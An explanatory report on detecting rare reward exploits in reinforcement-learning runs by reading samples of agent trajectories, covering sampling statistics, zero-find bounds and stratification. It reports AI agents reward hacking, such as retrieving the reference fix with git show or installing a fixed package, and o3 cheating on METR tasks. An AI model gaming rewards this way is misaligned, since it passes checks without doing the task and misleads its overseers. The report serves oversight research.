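# Finding rare reward exploits by human review of sampled trajectories

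## Why only a sample of trajectories gets read

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, usually called an agent, attempts a task. A program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. In work on games, one attempt from start to finish is called an episode. Agents built on language models work by writing messages and running commands on a computer. The full record of one of their attempts is usually called a trajectory, and it includes the agent's messages, its actions and their results, and its reasoning where the developer records it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system, defines the term the same way. Engineers also speak of rollouts and transcripts, which this report treats as trajectories.

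A reward only approximates what the developer wants. An exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns reward or a passing score without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that the training algorithm reinforces a trick that satisfies the scoring program just as it would reinforce a real solution. The two can also earn the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reward hacking as a property of how an agent obtained its reward, which a person or program can judge only by reading the trajectory.

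### An exploit in a game and an exploit in a code repository

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player steers a bird that flees from a coyote and collects points for eating birdseed. Agents trained on the game tend to discover a strategy that *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls the Score Exploit. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment on Level 1, which forces it to repeat part of that level. It earns more points there than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Its reward goes up, but it stops progressing through the game. A person watching the screen can see that something is wrong without special training.

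Developers of coding agents often build training tasks from the history of public software projects. They pick a bug report and the fix a programmer later wrote, restore the project to its state before the fix, and ask the agent to repair the bug. A program then runs hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass with the programmer's fix. If the agent's version passes, the agent receives the reward.

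The weak point is Git, the software that stores a project's successive versions, or commits. If the developer resets the project to an earlier version but leaves the later commits in the repository, the reference solution is still in the agent's working directory. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on a bug in the web framework Django used the command `git show` to retrieve the fix, then modified the target function and checked the result. The tests could not detect that it had copied the answer.

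Deleting the later commits prevents only one kind of exploit. The cases in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) include an agent that installed a newer release of the package it was supposed to repair and read the fix in the installed source, and another that looked up the change history of the original bug ticket. Weak tests can also reward wrong repairs. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 coding tasks that had passed a basic check and found that a plausible but wrong repair still earned full reward on 5,351 of them, about 30%.

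None of this is as noticeable as a bird waiting to be killed, because programmers routinely install packages and consult old commits. According to the judging instructions in *FrogNano* (2026), reading past commits is normal debugging, reading the future fix is a leak, and confusing the two is the most common source of false alarms. To tell them apart, a reader has to know which commit the agent started from and what it then opened.

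### From hours of play to a million transcripts

In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer watched every frame, but only for the first four and a half hours of training. During that time the game was slowed down, and the overseer blocked actions that the experimenters had declared catastrophic. A classifier trained on the overseer's decisions then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

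In their first attempt at Road Runner, the classifier blocked the usual Score Exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new version, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The classifier had been trained on 20,000 frames, about one for every 800 that the agent had played by then. The researchers still found the new exploit, because the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without any oversight, and videos showed why. An exploit this frequent shows up in a graph, and a few minutes of video are enough to identify it.

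Rare events take far more human time to find, even in Atari games. In Pong, the overseer needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 showed a catastrophic action, so collecting 120 examples took around four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid such actions, the proportion fell to about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculated that collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. They also estimated that a person would need at least a year to oversee 100 million frames, which an agent of the time might need to explore the game Montezuma's Revenge.

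Agent training is larger by a wide margin, and two developers have published usable figures. NVIDIA trained its model Nemotron 3 Super with more than 1.2 million rollouts across 21 environment configurations, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super*. Not all of these were long agent trajectories: the model card, NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b*, also lists mathematics, science and instruction following among the training tasks. The settings in NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* give 4,096 attempts per training step, each with a ceiling of about 49,000 tokens, later raised to about 65,000. (A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, often a fragment of a word.)

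Xiaomi's run for MiMo-V2.6 had fewer steps and much longer trajectories. Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 trajectories of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Xiaomi's training timeline covers 30 steps, which works out to about 750,000 trajectories for each of the two models it trained. The agents produced more than this, because the system discards a set of attempts when all pass or all fail.

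One million trajectories is therefore a realistic size for a run in 2026, and we will use it as the working example. Suppose that 100 of the million trajectories contain an exploit and that reviewers have time to read 500.

### The reading time

The research-agent trajectories that Li and colleagues assembled have a median length of slightly more than one million characters, or about 170,000 words at six characters per word, counting the space. A person who reads 250 words a minute, an assumed pace for ordinary prose, would need about 11 hours to read a trajectory of that length.

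The figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because people don't read code and terminal output the way they read ordinary prose. A reader will skip pages of repetitive logs and then spend ten minutes on one odd command. Xiaomi's trajectories are somewhat shorter. If a token is about four characters, which is a rule of thumb, each would take between five and seven hours to read. At 2,000 working hours a year, reading every trajectory in a single training step would take roughly 60 to 85 years of full-time work.

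In the working example, reading 500 trajectories at 11 hours each would take 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Reading the whole million would take about 5,500 years. Skimming at half an hour per trajectory would cut the 500 to about six weeks, but the million would still take 250 years, too long to be practical. Skimming also makes the reader less likely to notice an exploit, which is probably a serious problem when the evidence is a single command.

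So people read a sample. Reading 500 out of a million trajectories covers one in 2,000, and the exploits are rare. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on an automated search of evaluation logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The search found particular kinds of successful cheating in 0.1 to 0.3% of logs on two benchmarks and 4.8% on a third, figures they gave as lower bounds. Such rates explain why CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* cautions that spot-checking may not catch infrequent behaviour. The working example has 100 exploits in a million trajectories, or 0.01%, which is a tenth of the lowest of those rates.

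An exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts matters because training can make it more common. In the method Xiaomi used, the agent makes 16 attempts at the same task, and the algorithm reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward is above the average of the 16. If 15 attempts at a hard task fail honestly and the sixteenth passes by copying the fix, the copied solution gets all the reinforcement. Without it, all 16 attempts would have failed and the system would have discarded them, so the task influences the agent only because of the exploit. Xiaomi's grading program resets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero before it computes the average, but hacks that it doesn't confirm can still be reinforced.

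Reading only a sample raises two questions. The first is how the chance of catching an exploit depends on how rare it is and how many trajectories people can read. The second is how many exploits a program would find in the trajectories nobody read if it scanned all one million and marked the suspicious ones, which is far from obvious.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Prevalence is the share of trajectories that contain the exploit, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. The review budget is the number of trajectories that people can read, here 500. A flagger is any program that marks trajectories for a person to read, whether it searches for a fixed phrase or uses a language model.

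Three more terms describe how well the flagging works, and they are easiest to understand from counts. Suppose a flagger checks the million trajectories and gets the following result (the numbers are invented).

| | Contains the exploit | No exploit | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the chance that the flagger marks a trajectory that contains the exploit. Here it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The term also applies to human readers, because a person can read a whole trajectory and still miss the exploit. The false positive rate is the share of exploit-free trajectories that the flagger marks, which here is 1,000 out of 999,900, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that contain an exploit, which here is 80 out of 1,080, or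 about 7%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged trajectories that are clean, which is a serious mistake when exploits are rare. Clean trajectories outnumber exploits by almost 10,000 to one, so a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms for every exploit, and more than nine in ten flagged trajectories are clean. A flagger that marked every use of Git history in a coding run would do far worse, because so much of that use is legitimate.

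The 1,080 flagged trajectories in this example are also more than twice what the review budget covers. Reading all of them at 11 hours each would take about six working years, so people would have to choose which ones to read.

The 20 missed exploits are among the 998,920 trajectories that the program did not flag. In a real case, the team would not know how many exploits the program had missed. Given enough hours, the team could read every flagged trajectory and separate the real exploits from the false alarms, but this would measure only the program's precision, not its sensitivity. To learn anything about the missed exploits, the team has to read some of the unflagged trajectories too.

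## How many trajectories must be read to find a rare exploit

Suppose that reviewers pick trajectories at random and recognise the exploit whenever they read a trajectory that contains it. Each trajectory they pick then has probability p of containing the exploit and probability 1 − p of being clean. If the picks are independent, two trajectories are both clean with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n trajectories are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the reviewers find something, so

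chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the running example, p is 0.0001 and n is 500. The chance that none of the 500 trajectories contains the exploit is 0.9999^500, or 95.1%. One person would therefore spend nearly three years reading for a 4.9% chance of finding it.

For small p, (1 − p)^n is almost equal to e^(−np). The product np is the average number of exploits in a sample of this size, here 0.05. While np is well below 1, the chance of finding at least one exploit is roughly np, so doubling the sample to 1,000 nearly doubles the chance, to 9.5%. As np grows, each additional read adds less to the chance. With 10,000 reads, np is 1 and the chance is 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 reads, which makes np about 3.

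| Prevalence | Exploits in the million | Chance that 500 reads find one | Reads for a 95% chance, independent picks | Reads for a 95% chance, no trajectory read twice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,000 | 99% | 299 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 39% | 2,995 | 2,990 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4.9% | 29,956 | about 29,500 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.5% | 299,572 | about 259,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 0.05% | about 3 million | 950,000 |

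The budget of 500 trajectories is enough to find an exploit that occurs in one trajectory out of 100, but far too small for one that occurs in one out of 10,000. Reading the 29,956 trajectories needed for the rarer exploit would take about 165 working years at 11 hours each, or seven and a half at half an hour each.

Safety tests of AI models have the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same sample sizes as the table for prevalences from 1% to 0.001%. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, close to the review budget here. Kaur calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would still show no harmful responses on a test of that size 59% of the time.

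Researchers can mistake such a result for a fact about the model. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) made a tool fail at random at set rates and studied how AI models reacted. At the three lowest rates, from 0.1% down to 0.01%, none of the 90 groups of at most 50 trials had a failure. The formula predicts about 88 empty groups out of 90, so the result reflects the low failure rates and small groups rather than the models' behaviour.

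### The number read and the share read

Setting the review budget as a percentage of the run is a mistake, because the formula does not include the run's size. For example, in three runs of 10,000, one million and 100 million trajectories, each with a prevalence of 0.01%, reading 500 trajectories gives a 5.0% chance of finding an exploit in the smallest run and a 4.9% chance in each of the other two. Reading 0.05% of each run means reading 5, 500 and 50,000 trajectories, which gives chances of 0.05%, 4.9% and 99.3%.

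The slight advantage in the smallest run arises because reviewers don't read the same trajectory twice. Each clean trajectory they set aside leaves the exploits a little more concentrated in the rest. For a run of N trajectories, K of which contain the exploit, the first pick is clean with probability (N − K)/N. If it is, the second is clean with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all n picks. Multiplying these fractions gives the exact answer, which statisticians call the hypergeometric form:

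chance of no find = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n trajectories from N. In the running example, the exact chance of finding the exploit is 4.878%, and the simple formula gives 4.877%. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection match a description, uses the simple formula because its error is tiny and on the safe side. The formula slightly overstates the chance that a sample contains no exploit.

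The exact formula matters when reviewers read a substantial share of the trajectories. If only one trajectory in the million contains the exploit, the simple formula gives about 3 million reads, which is more than the run contains. The exact answer is 950,000, because the single exploit is equally likely to be anywhere. Reviewers can also read a large share of a small evaluation. If it has 400 trajectories, a budget of 500 reads covers them all. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for plant inspectors looking for pests in traded goods, covers both situations, with hypergeometric sample sizes for small lots in one appendix and sample sizes based on the simpler formulas for large lots in another.

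### What 500 clean trajectories rule out

Suppose the reviewers have read their 500 trajectories and found no exploits. The observed rate is zero, so the usual margin of error, which is computed from that rate, is also zero. *SignalCount* points out that a margin of zero would imply a certainty the sample can't support.

A better approach is to ask how high the prevalence p could be before a clean sample of n trajectories became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the limit is the p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 500 reads, this is 0.597%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is very close to 3/n, or 0.6%. This limit is the zero-find bound at 95% confidence, and the shortcut 3/n is called the rule of three.

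In a run of one million trajectories, 0.6% is 6,000. A clean review of 500 is therefore compatible with any number of exploits from zero to almost 6,000, including the 100 in the running example.

The 5% level is a convention, and teams can choose another. *SignalCount* uses a 10% chance of drawing a sample with no exploits, which lowers the bound to about 2.3/n, or 0.46% for 500 reads. Allowing only a 1% chance raises it to 4.6/n, or 0.92%.

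The rule became well known through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. One of the article's examples is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's risk, so the 167 patients did not show that the new agent was safer.

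Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The rule is close to the exact bound even for small samples. For 20 patients, it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

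### Why the bound is not a probability about the exploit

If 0.6% of trajectories contained the exploit, about 5% of samples of 500 would contain no examples of it. This doesn't mean that, after a clean sample, there is a 95% probability that the prevalence is below 0.6%. To calculate that probability, the team also needs to say how likely each prevalence was before anyone read any trajectories.

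Suppose the team knows that either none of the run's trajectories contain an exploit or exactly 0.01% do, and considers both equally likely. A sample of 500 trajectories would always be clean in the first case and would be clean 95.1% of the time in the second, so 500 clean reads lower the probability that the run contains exploits only from 50% to 48.7%. If the second possibility were 1% instead of 0.01%, the same reads would lower it to about 0.7%. Kaur uses such comparisons to argue against dismissing clean results altogether, since they provide strong evidence about common failures, though almost none about rare ones.

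The oldest way to supply the missing assumption is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. It assumes that every prevalence from 0 to 100% is equally likely in advance. After n clean trajectories, the probability that the next one contains the exploit is 1/(n + 2), which for 500 reads is about 0.2%, or 2,000 trajectories in a million. On the same assumption, the prevalence does have a 95% probability of being below about 3/(n + 1), which for 500 reads is 0.599%, almost the same as the 0.6% given by the rule of three.

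But the assumption implies even odds, before any reading, that more than half of all trajectories contain the exploit, which few people would accept. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other supposedly neutral starting assumptions give very different answers when the count is zero. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, the 95% limit for 500 clean reads would be about 0.38%.

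They recommend using what is already known about the risk. For the contrast agent, they assumed in advance that the new risk was probably similar to the old one, with a 95% chance of being less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% upper limit on the risk was 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

A team with records of earlier training runs could do the same. If it gave those records the weight of one exploit in 1,000 trajectories, its 95% limit after 500 clean reads would be 0.2% instead of 0.6%. Most of that improvement comes from the 1,000 earlier trajectories, so the lower limit can be trusted only to the extent that the new run resembles the earlier ones. That resemblance is hard to defend for an exploit that nobody has seen before. In that case, the team should probably report the plain bound and give any calculation that uses earlier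 runs separately.

Using the bound as an estimate in further calculations also causes trouble. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that its pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. For example, suppose reviewers looked for six kinds of exploit in the same 500 trajectories and found none. Adding the six bounds of 0.6% gives 3.6%, but the bound for all six together is still 0.6%, because the reviewers found no exploit of any of the six kinds in 500 trajectories.

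A high estimate can also be the less cautious one. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when one of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder. Hers was the test's first positive result, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound as the test's false positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, while their own best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. A team making the same error could dismiss the first alarm from a flagger that had never raised a false one.

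### When readers miss exploits

All these figures assume that readers have a sensitivity of 100%. If their sensitivity is s, a trajectory leads to a find only when it contains the exploit and the reader notices, which has probability p × s. The formula becomes

chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

Veterinary epidemiologists use this version to decide how many animals to test before declaring a herd free of a disease, and AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* lists it. Most earlier surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) describes these assumptions as almost never valid.

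Calculations that leave out s assume that readers notice every exploit they come across. If readers notice only half (s = 0.5), the chance of a find in the running example drops from 4.9% to 2.5%, and a 95% chance takes about 60,000 reads instead of 30,000. The zero-find bound becomes 3/(ns), which for 500 clean reads is 1.2%, or 12,000 trajectories in a million.

The formula also helps a team choose between careful reading and skimming. The chance of a find depends on n × s, so a team with fixed hours should make that product as large as possible. In the time that 500 careful reads take, reviewers could skim 11,000 trajectories at half an hour each. Even if careful readers notice every exploit, skimming finds more as long as skimmers notice more than one in 22. If they noticed 30%, the chance of at least one find in the running example would rise from 4.9% to 28%.

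The value of s is an average over different kinds of exploit. A skimmer may notice every agent that deletes its tests but never notice one that opens the wrong commit. In that case, s is zero for the second kind, and skimming more trajectories will not find it. How often people notice exploits in practice has to be measured.

Extra checks can lower s as well. The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) warns that a testing procedure designed to eliminate nearly all false positives will miss more real cases, and that the sample size has to allow for this. If a team counts an exploit only when two reviewers independently notice it, and each notices 70% of exploits, s falls to 49%, provided their misses are unrelated. It would be better to take a closer look whenever either reviewer suspects an exploit.

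### Seeing one exploit, estimating the rate and excluding it

The number of trajectories a team must read varies greatly with its purpose. If an exploit occurs in a fraction p of trajectories, a team must read about 3/p trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This may be all the team needs, because one clear example of an agent copying the reference solution is enough to justify fixing the environment.

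One instance is weak evidence of how common the exploit is. If reviewers in the running example happen to find one exploit among their 500 trajectories, the observed rate is 0.2%, twenty times the true prevalence. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or about 50 to 11,000 of the million trajectories.

Estimating the rate takes many finds. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns rare outputs of language models, gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true rate. With p and n as above, it is

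√((1 − p)/(np))

An error of 10% therefore requires about 100/p reads, enough to find about 100 exploits. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, also gives 100/p as the number of reads needed with plain sampling. That is more than 30 times as many as it takes to see one instance. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 100/p is a million reads, the size of the whole run. Because no trajectory is read twice, the corrected number is half a million. Even an error of 30% requires about 100,000 reads.

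Excluding the exploit is harder still, but a team can exclude a prevalence above a tolerance it sets beforehand. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) analyses a rule of this kind. For a tolerance of 1%, reviewers need 299 clean trajectories in a row before they may claim that the prevalence is below 1%. If the true prevalence were exactly 1%, they would see such a run only 5% of the time. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the claim would be true, but reviewers would still find an exploit before the 299th read 78% of the time. To pass the check reliably, a team needs either a much lower prevalence or a more lenient tolerance.

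The team could rule out the exploit entirely only by reading every trajectory and missing nothing. Otherwise, the exploit could still be common enough to matter later. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people use these models so widely that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. An exploit in one of every 10,000 trajectories would occur about 10,000 times in 100 million uses, if the rate stayed the same.

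### Conditions for using the formula

Reviewers need some agreement on what counts as an exploit to be able to recognise one. Kaur makes a similar point about safety tests, where the measured rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, so a stricter judge will record a higher rate for the same behaviour. If one reviewer considers reading the project's later commits an exploit and another considers it normal debugging, they are estimating two different prevalences. The zero-find bound also covers only behaviour that the reviewers would have counted as an exploit.

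The sample also has to be random, with every trajectory in the run equally likely to be picked. Reviewers who open the most recent, shortest or highest-scoring trajectories may find more exploits or fewer, but they can't use 3/n to draw conclusions about the rest. The same applies if the system discards some trajectories before anyone can pick them. A bound from one run doesn't carry over to the next unless there is reason to think the two are similar, because new tasks can offer new shortcuts.

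The detection formula assumes that reads are independent. It holds if reviewers pick 500 trajectories separately from the whole run, even when the exploits are confined to a few tasks, but not if they pick tasks and then read all 16 attempts at each. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or cheat in the same way. Statisticians measure this loss of independence with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trajectories per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Dividing the number of reads by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent reads, although Kaur cautions that using the result in the detection formula is only a rough approximation. With 16 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.5, so 500 reads are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. If all 16 attempts at a task always had the same outcome, they would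 be equivalent to about 31.

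## Which trajectories to sample, and when in training

Reviewers usually know a trajectory's task, its reward, and the training step that produced it before they open it. A purely random sample ignores this information. Using the information to choose trajectories takes almost no extra effort and can raise the chance of finding an exploit by more than doubling the review budget would, but a badly chosen sample can bring that chance close to zero.

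### Exploits confined to a few tasks

Suppose a run of a million trajectories consists of 1,000 tasks with 1,000 attempts at each. One task has a flaw that lets the agent copy the answer, and the agent does so in half of its attempts. The exploit's prevalence is then 500 in a million, or 0.05%. If readers notice every exploit in the trajectories they read, their chance of finding at least one depends on how they choose which trajectories to read.

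| How reviewers choose | 500 reads | 1,000 reads |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random from the whole run | 22% | 39% |
| One attempt from each task, for as many tasks as the budget covers | 25% | 50% |
| Ten tasks at random, with the reads divided equally among them | 1% | 1% |

A random sample of 1,000 attempts includes one per task on average, but about 37% of tasks get no reads and 26% get two or more. Reading one attempt from every task guarantees that the flawed task gets a read, and that read has a 50% chance of showing the exploit. A random sample would need 1,386 reads for the same chance.

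Reading many attempts at ten tasks is a poor way to find the exploit, because the ten include the flawed task only 1% of the time. Reading more attempts at the same tasks can't help if the flawed one isn't among them, and if it is, a reviewer needs far fewer than 50 attempts to see the exploit.

Stratified sampling divides a population into groups, or strata, and takes a set number from each. Reading many attempts at each of a few tasks instead concentrates the sample in a few groups, and the design effect is the factor by which this reduces the effective sample size. The correlation within a task, ρ, is the variance of the exploit rate across tasks divided by p(1 − p), which here is 0.00024975/0.00049975, or almost exactly 0.5. With 50 attempts from each of ten tasks, the design effect is 25.5. The 500 reads are therefore equivalent to about 20 independent ones, which would find an exploit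 with a 0.05% rate 1% of the time, as in the table.

With one read per task, the design effect is 1, so the estimated rate is as precise as one from a simple random sample. Covering every task makes it more precise, because differences between tasks no longer add to the sampling error. The variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ, which is one half here, so 1,000 stratified reads estimate the rate as precisely as 2,000 random ones.

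Stratifying by task helps less when there are many more tasks than reads. With 16 attempts per task, a million trajectories could cover 62,500 tasks, and 500 random reads would seldom repeat a task. Broader strata, such as the source of the tasks or the type of scoring program, are more useful in such a run.

Exploit rates can differ greatly between sets of tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long technical tasks, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of its runs on one set, HCAST, and in over 30% on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. At those rates, a reviewer would need to read 427 randomly chosen runs from HCAST, but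 only nine from RE-Bench, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt to cheat.

A habit that spread through ChatGPT was even more concentrated. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward for a "Nerdy" personality setting had favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 27 times their share of responses. If an exploit with a prevalence of 0.01% were equally concentrated, reading 500 trajectories from the right 2.5% would find it 74% of the time, compared with 4.9% for 500 random trajectories.

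It is hard to know in advance which 2.5% of the run to sample. OpenAI made the connection only after users and employees had noticed the goblins. A team that only suspects a stratum could split its reads equally between that stratum and the rest of the run. It would still have a 49% chance of finding the exploit if the suspicion is right, and half its reads would cover the other 97.5% of the run in case it is wrong.

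### Reading the trajectories that passed

Exploits earn reward, so reviewers are more likely to find one if they sample only from trajectories that earned reward. Suppose a fifth of the trajectories in the running example pass, including all 100 that contain the exploit. The prevalence among these 200,000 trajectories is then 0.05%, and reading 500 of them gives a 22% chance of finding at least one exploit. Sampling from the whole run would take 2,500 reads to reach the same chance.

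In general, reading only passes multiplies the prevalence by

share of exploits that pass / share of all trajectories that pass

The multiplier is only 1.1 on easy tasks, where 90% of attempts pass, but it is 100 on tasks where 1% pass. On those harder tasks, a reviewer who read 500 trajectories would have a 99% chance of finding the exploit.

Comparing attempts at the same task can narrow the search further. A pass is more surprising when the other 15 attempts failed than when they also passed. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 of the million trajectories are the only pass in their group, and that these include half of the exploits. The prevalence in that set is then 0.5%, and reading 500 of its trajectories at random would find at least one exploit 92% of the time. The training algorithm also reinforces these lone passes most strongly.

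METR used a similar method on RE-Bench, where scores have no fixed ceiling. Its staff first read the runs with anomalously high scores. In the three task families where this revealed cheating, they then read every run and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed. On HCAST, many tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1, so a cheating run doesn't stand out from an honest success. METR used a language model to search those runs instead. In a comparison on RE-Bench runs by an older model, the high-score method found three cases of cheating and missed two that the language model caught.

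A failed attempt to cheat earns nothing, so it is not an exploit by the definition used here, but it is still worth finding because the same method may succeed after more training. A search for outliers would also miss exploits that raise a partial score only slightly. Reviewers should therefore read some trajectories that failed or had ordinary scores, even though each is less likely to show an exploit.

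### Turning an uneven sample into a rate

A sample that favours suspicious trajectories will overstate how common the behaviour is, unless the team corrects for how it chose them. Suppose reviewers want to know how often the agent tries to cheat, successfully or not. They read 400 of the 200,000 trajectories that passed and 100 of the 800,000 that failed, and find two attempts in the first group and one in the second. Without that correction, three attempts in 500 trajectories gives a rate of 0.6%.

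But each pass they read represents 500 trajectories, and each failure represents 8,000. The estimated number of attempts to cheat is 2 × 500 + 1 × 8,000 = 9,000, or 0.9% of the run. Without the one attempt found among the failures, the estimate would have been 1,000, or 0.1%. That one trajectory changes the estimate ninefold because they read so few failures. A team that mainly wants to see an exploit can accept this uncertainty, but one that has to report a rate should read more failures.

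The zero-find bound must also account for how trajectories were selected. If reviewers read 500 passing trajectories and find no exploit, the upper bound is 0.6% of the passes, or 1,200 trajectories. If every trajectory that uses the exploit passes, this is also a bound of 0.12% on the whole run, five times tighter than 500 reads sampled at random from the whole run would give. It places no limit on exploits in failed attempts. The team can make these corrections only if it recorded how it selected each trajectory, and a reviewer who opened whatever looked odd has no selection probability to record.

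### Growth of a rewarded exploit

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so an exploit that is rare at first may become common later in training. If it does, a team could eventually find it by reading a few trajectories at every step.

The simplest model of the process multiplies the odds of the exploit, p/(1 − p), by the same factor at every step. If p₀ is the starting prevalence and the odds double every d steps, then after t steps

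p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × 2^(t/d)

This is logistic growth. While the exploit is rare, its prevalence doubles every d steps. Growth slows as the exploit becomes common, because less other behaviour remains for it to replace.

Suppose an exploit initially appears in one of every 100,000 trajectories, its odds double every ten training steps, and reviewers read new random trajectories at each step.

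| Step | Prevalence | Chance of a find so far, 20 reads a step | Chance of a find so far, 40 reads a step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 51 | 0.03% | 9% | 17% |
| 81 | 0.26% | 53% | 78% |
| 91 | 0.5% | 78% | 95% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 167 | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If reviewers read 20 trajectories a step, the chance that they have found the exploit reaches 95% at step 101, after 2,020 reads. Reading twice as many per step moves this only ten steps earlier, which is the time the exploit's prevalence takes to double. Reading five a step, or about 600 in all, delays it to step 121, when the prevalence is about 4%. The exploit's growth therefore affects the time of detection much more than extra reading does.

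A short calculation shows why. Most of the exploits produced up to any point come from the last few doublings, so with r reads a step the expected number of finds so far is about r × p × d/ln 2, where p is the current prevalence. A 95% chance of a find requires about three expected finds, which gives

prevalence at a 95% chance of a find ≈ 2.1/(r × d)

The starting prevalence doesn't appear in the result. An exploit that starts ten times rarer takes longer to reach this level, but reviewers find it at roughly the same prevalence.

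Growth is also a reason to read the latest trajectories first. Suppose the running example's million trajectories come from 100 steps of 10,000 each, and the odds of the exploit double every ten steps. About 50 of the 100 exploits are then in the last ten steps, where the prevalence is 0.05%. Spending all 500 reads there raises the chance of finding an exploit from 4.9% to 22%. If a fifth of trajectories pass, reading only passing trajectories from those steps raises the chance to 71%. If the prevalence is constant, reading late does not reduce the chance of detection. It does reduce it if the exploit was common early and then faded, and finding no exploits is evidence only about the steps that reviewers sampled.

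### Growth curves measured in training

Small experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) come close to testing the model directly. The company trained a one-billion-parameter language model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 outputs per step. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

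| Rewarded word | Share of outputs with the word before training | Steps until half the outputs had it | Steps per doubling of the odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 3.1 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 3.0 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 5.7 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 5.4 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | about 11 |

For words that start in more than 1% of outputs, the logistic model fits well, and the odds double about every three steps. Rarer words took longer than the model predicts. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an initial search phase, which is plausible given the batch size. When a word appears in 0.16% of outputs, only about one batch in five contains it, and the algorithm can't reinforce a word that no output contains.

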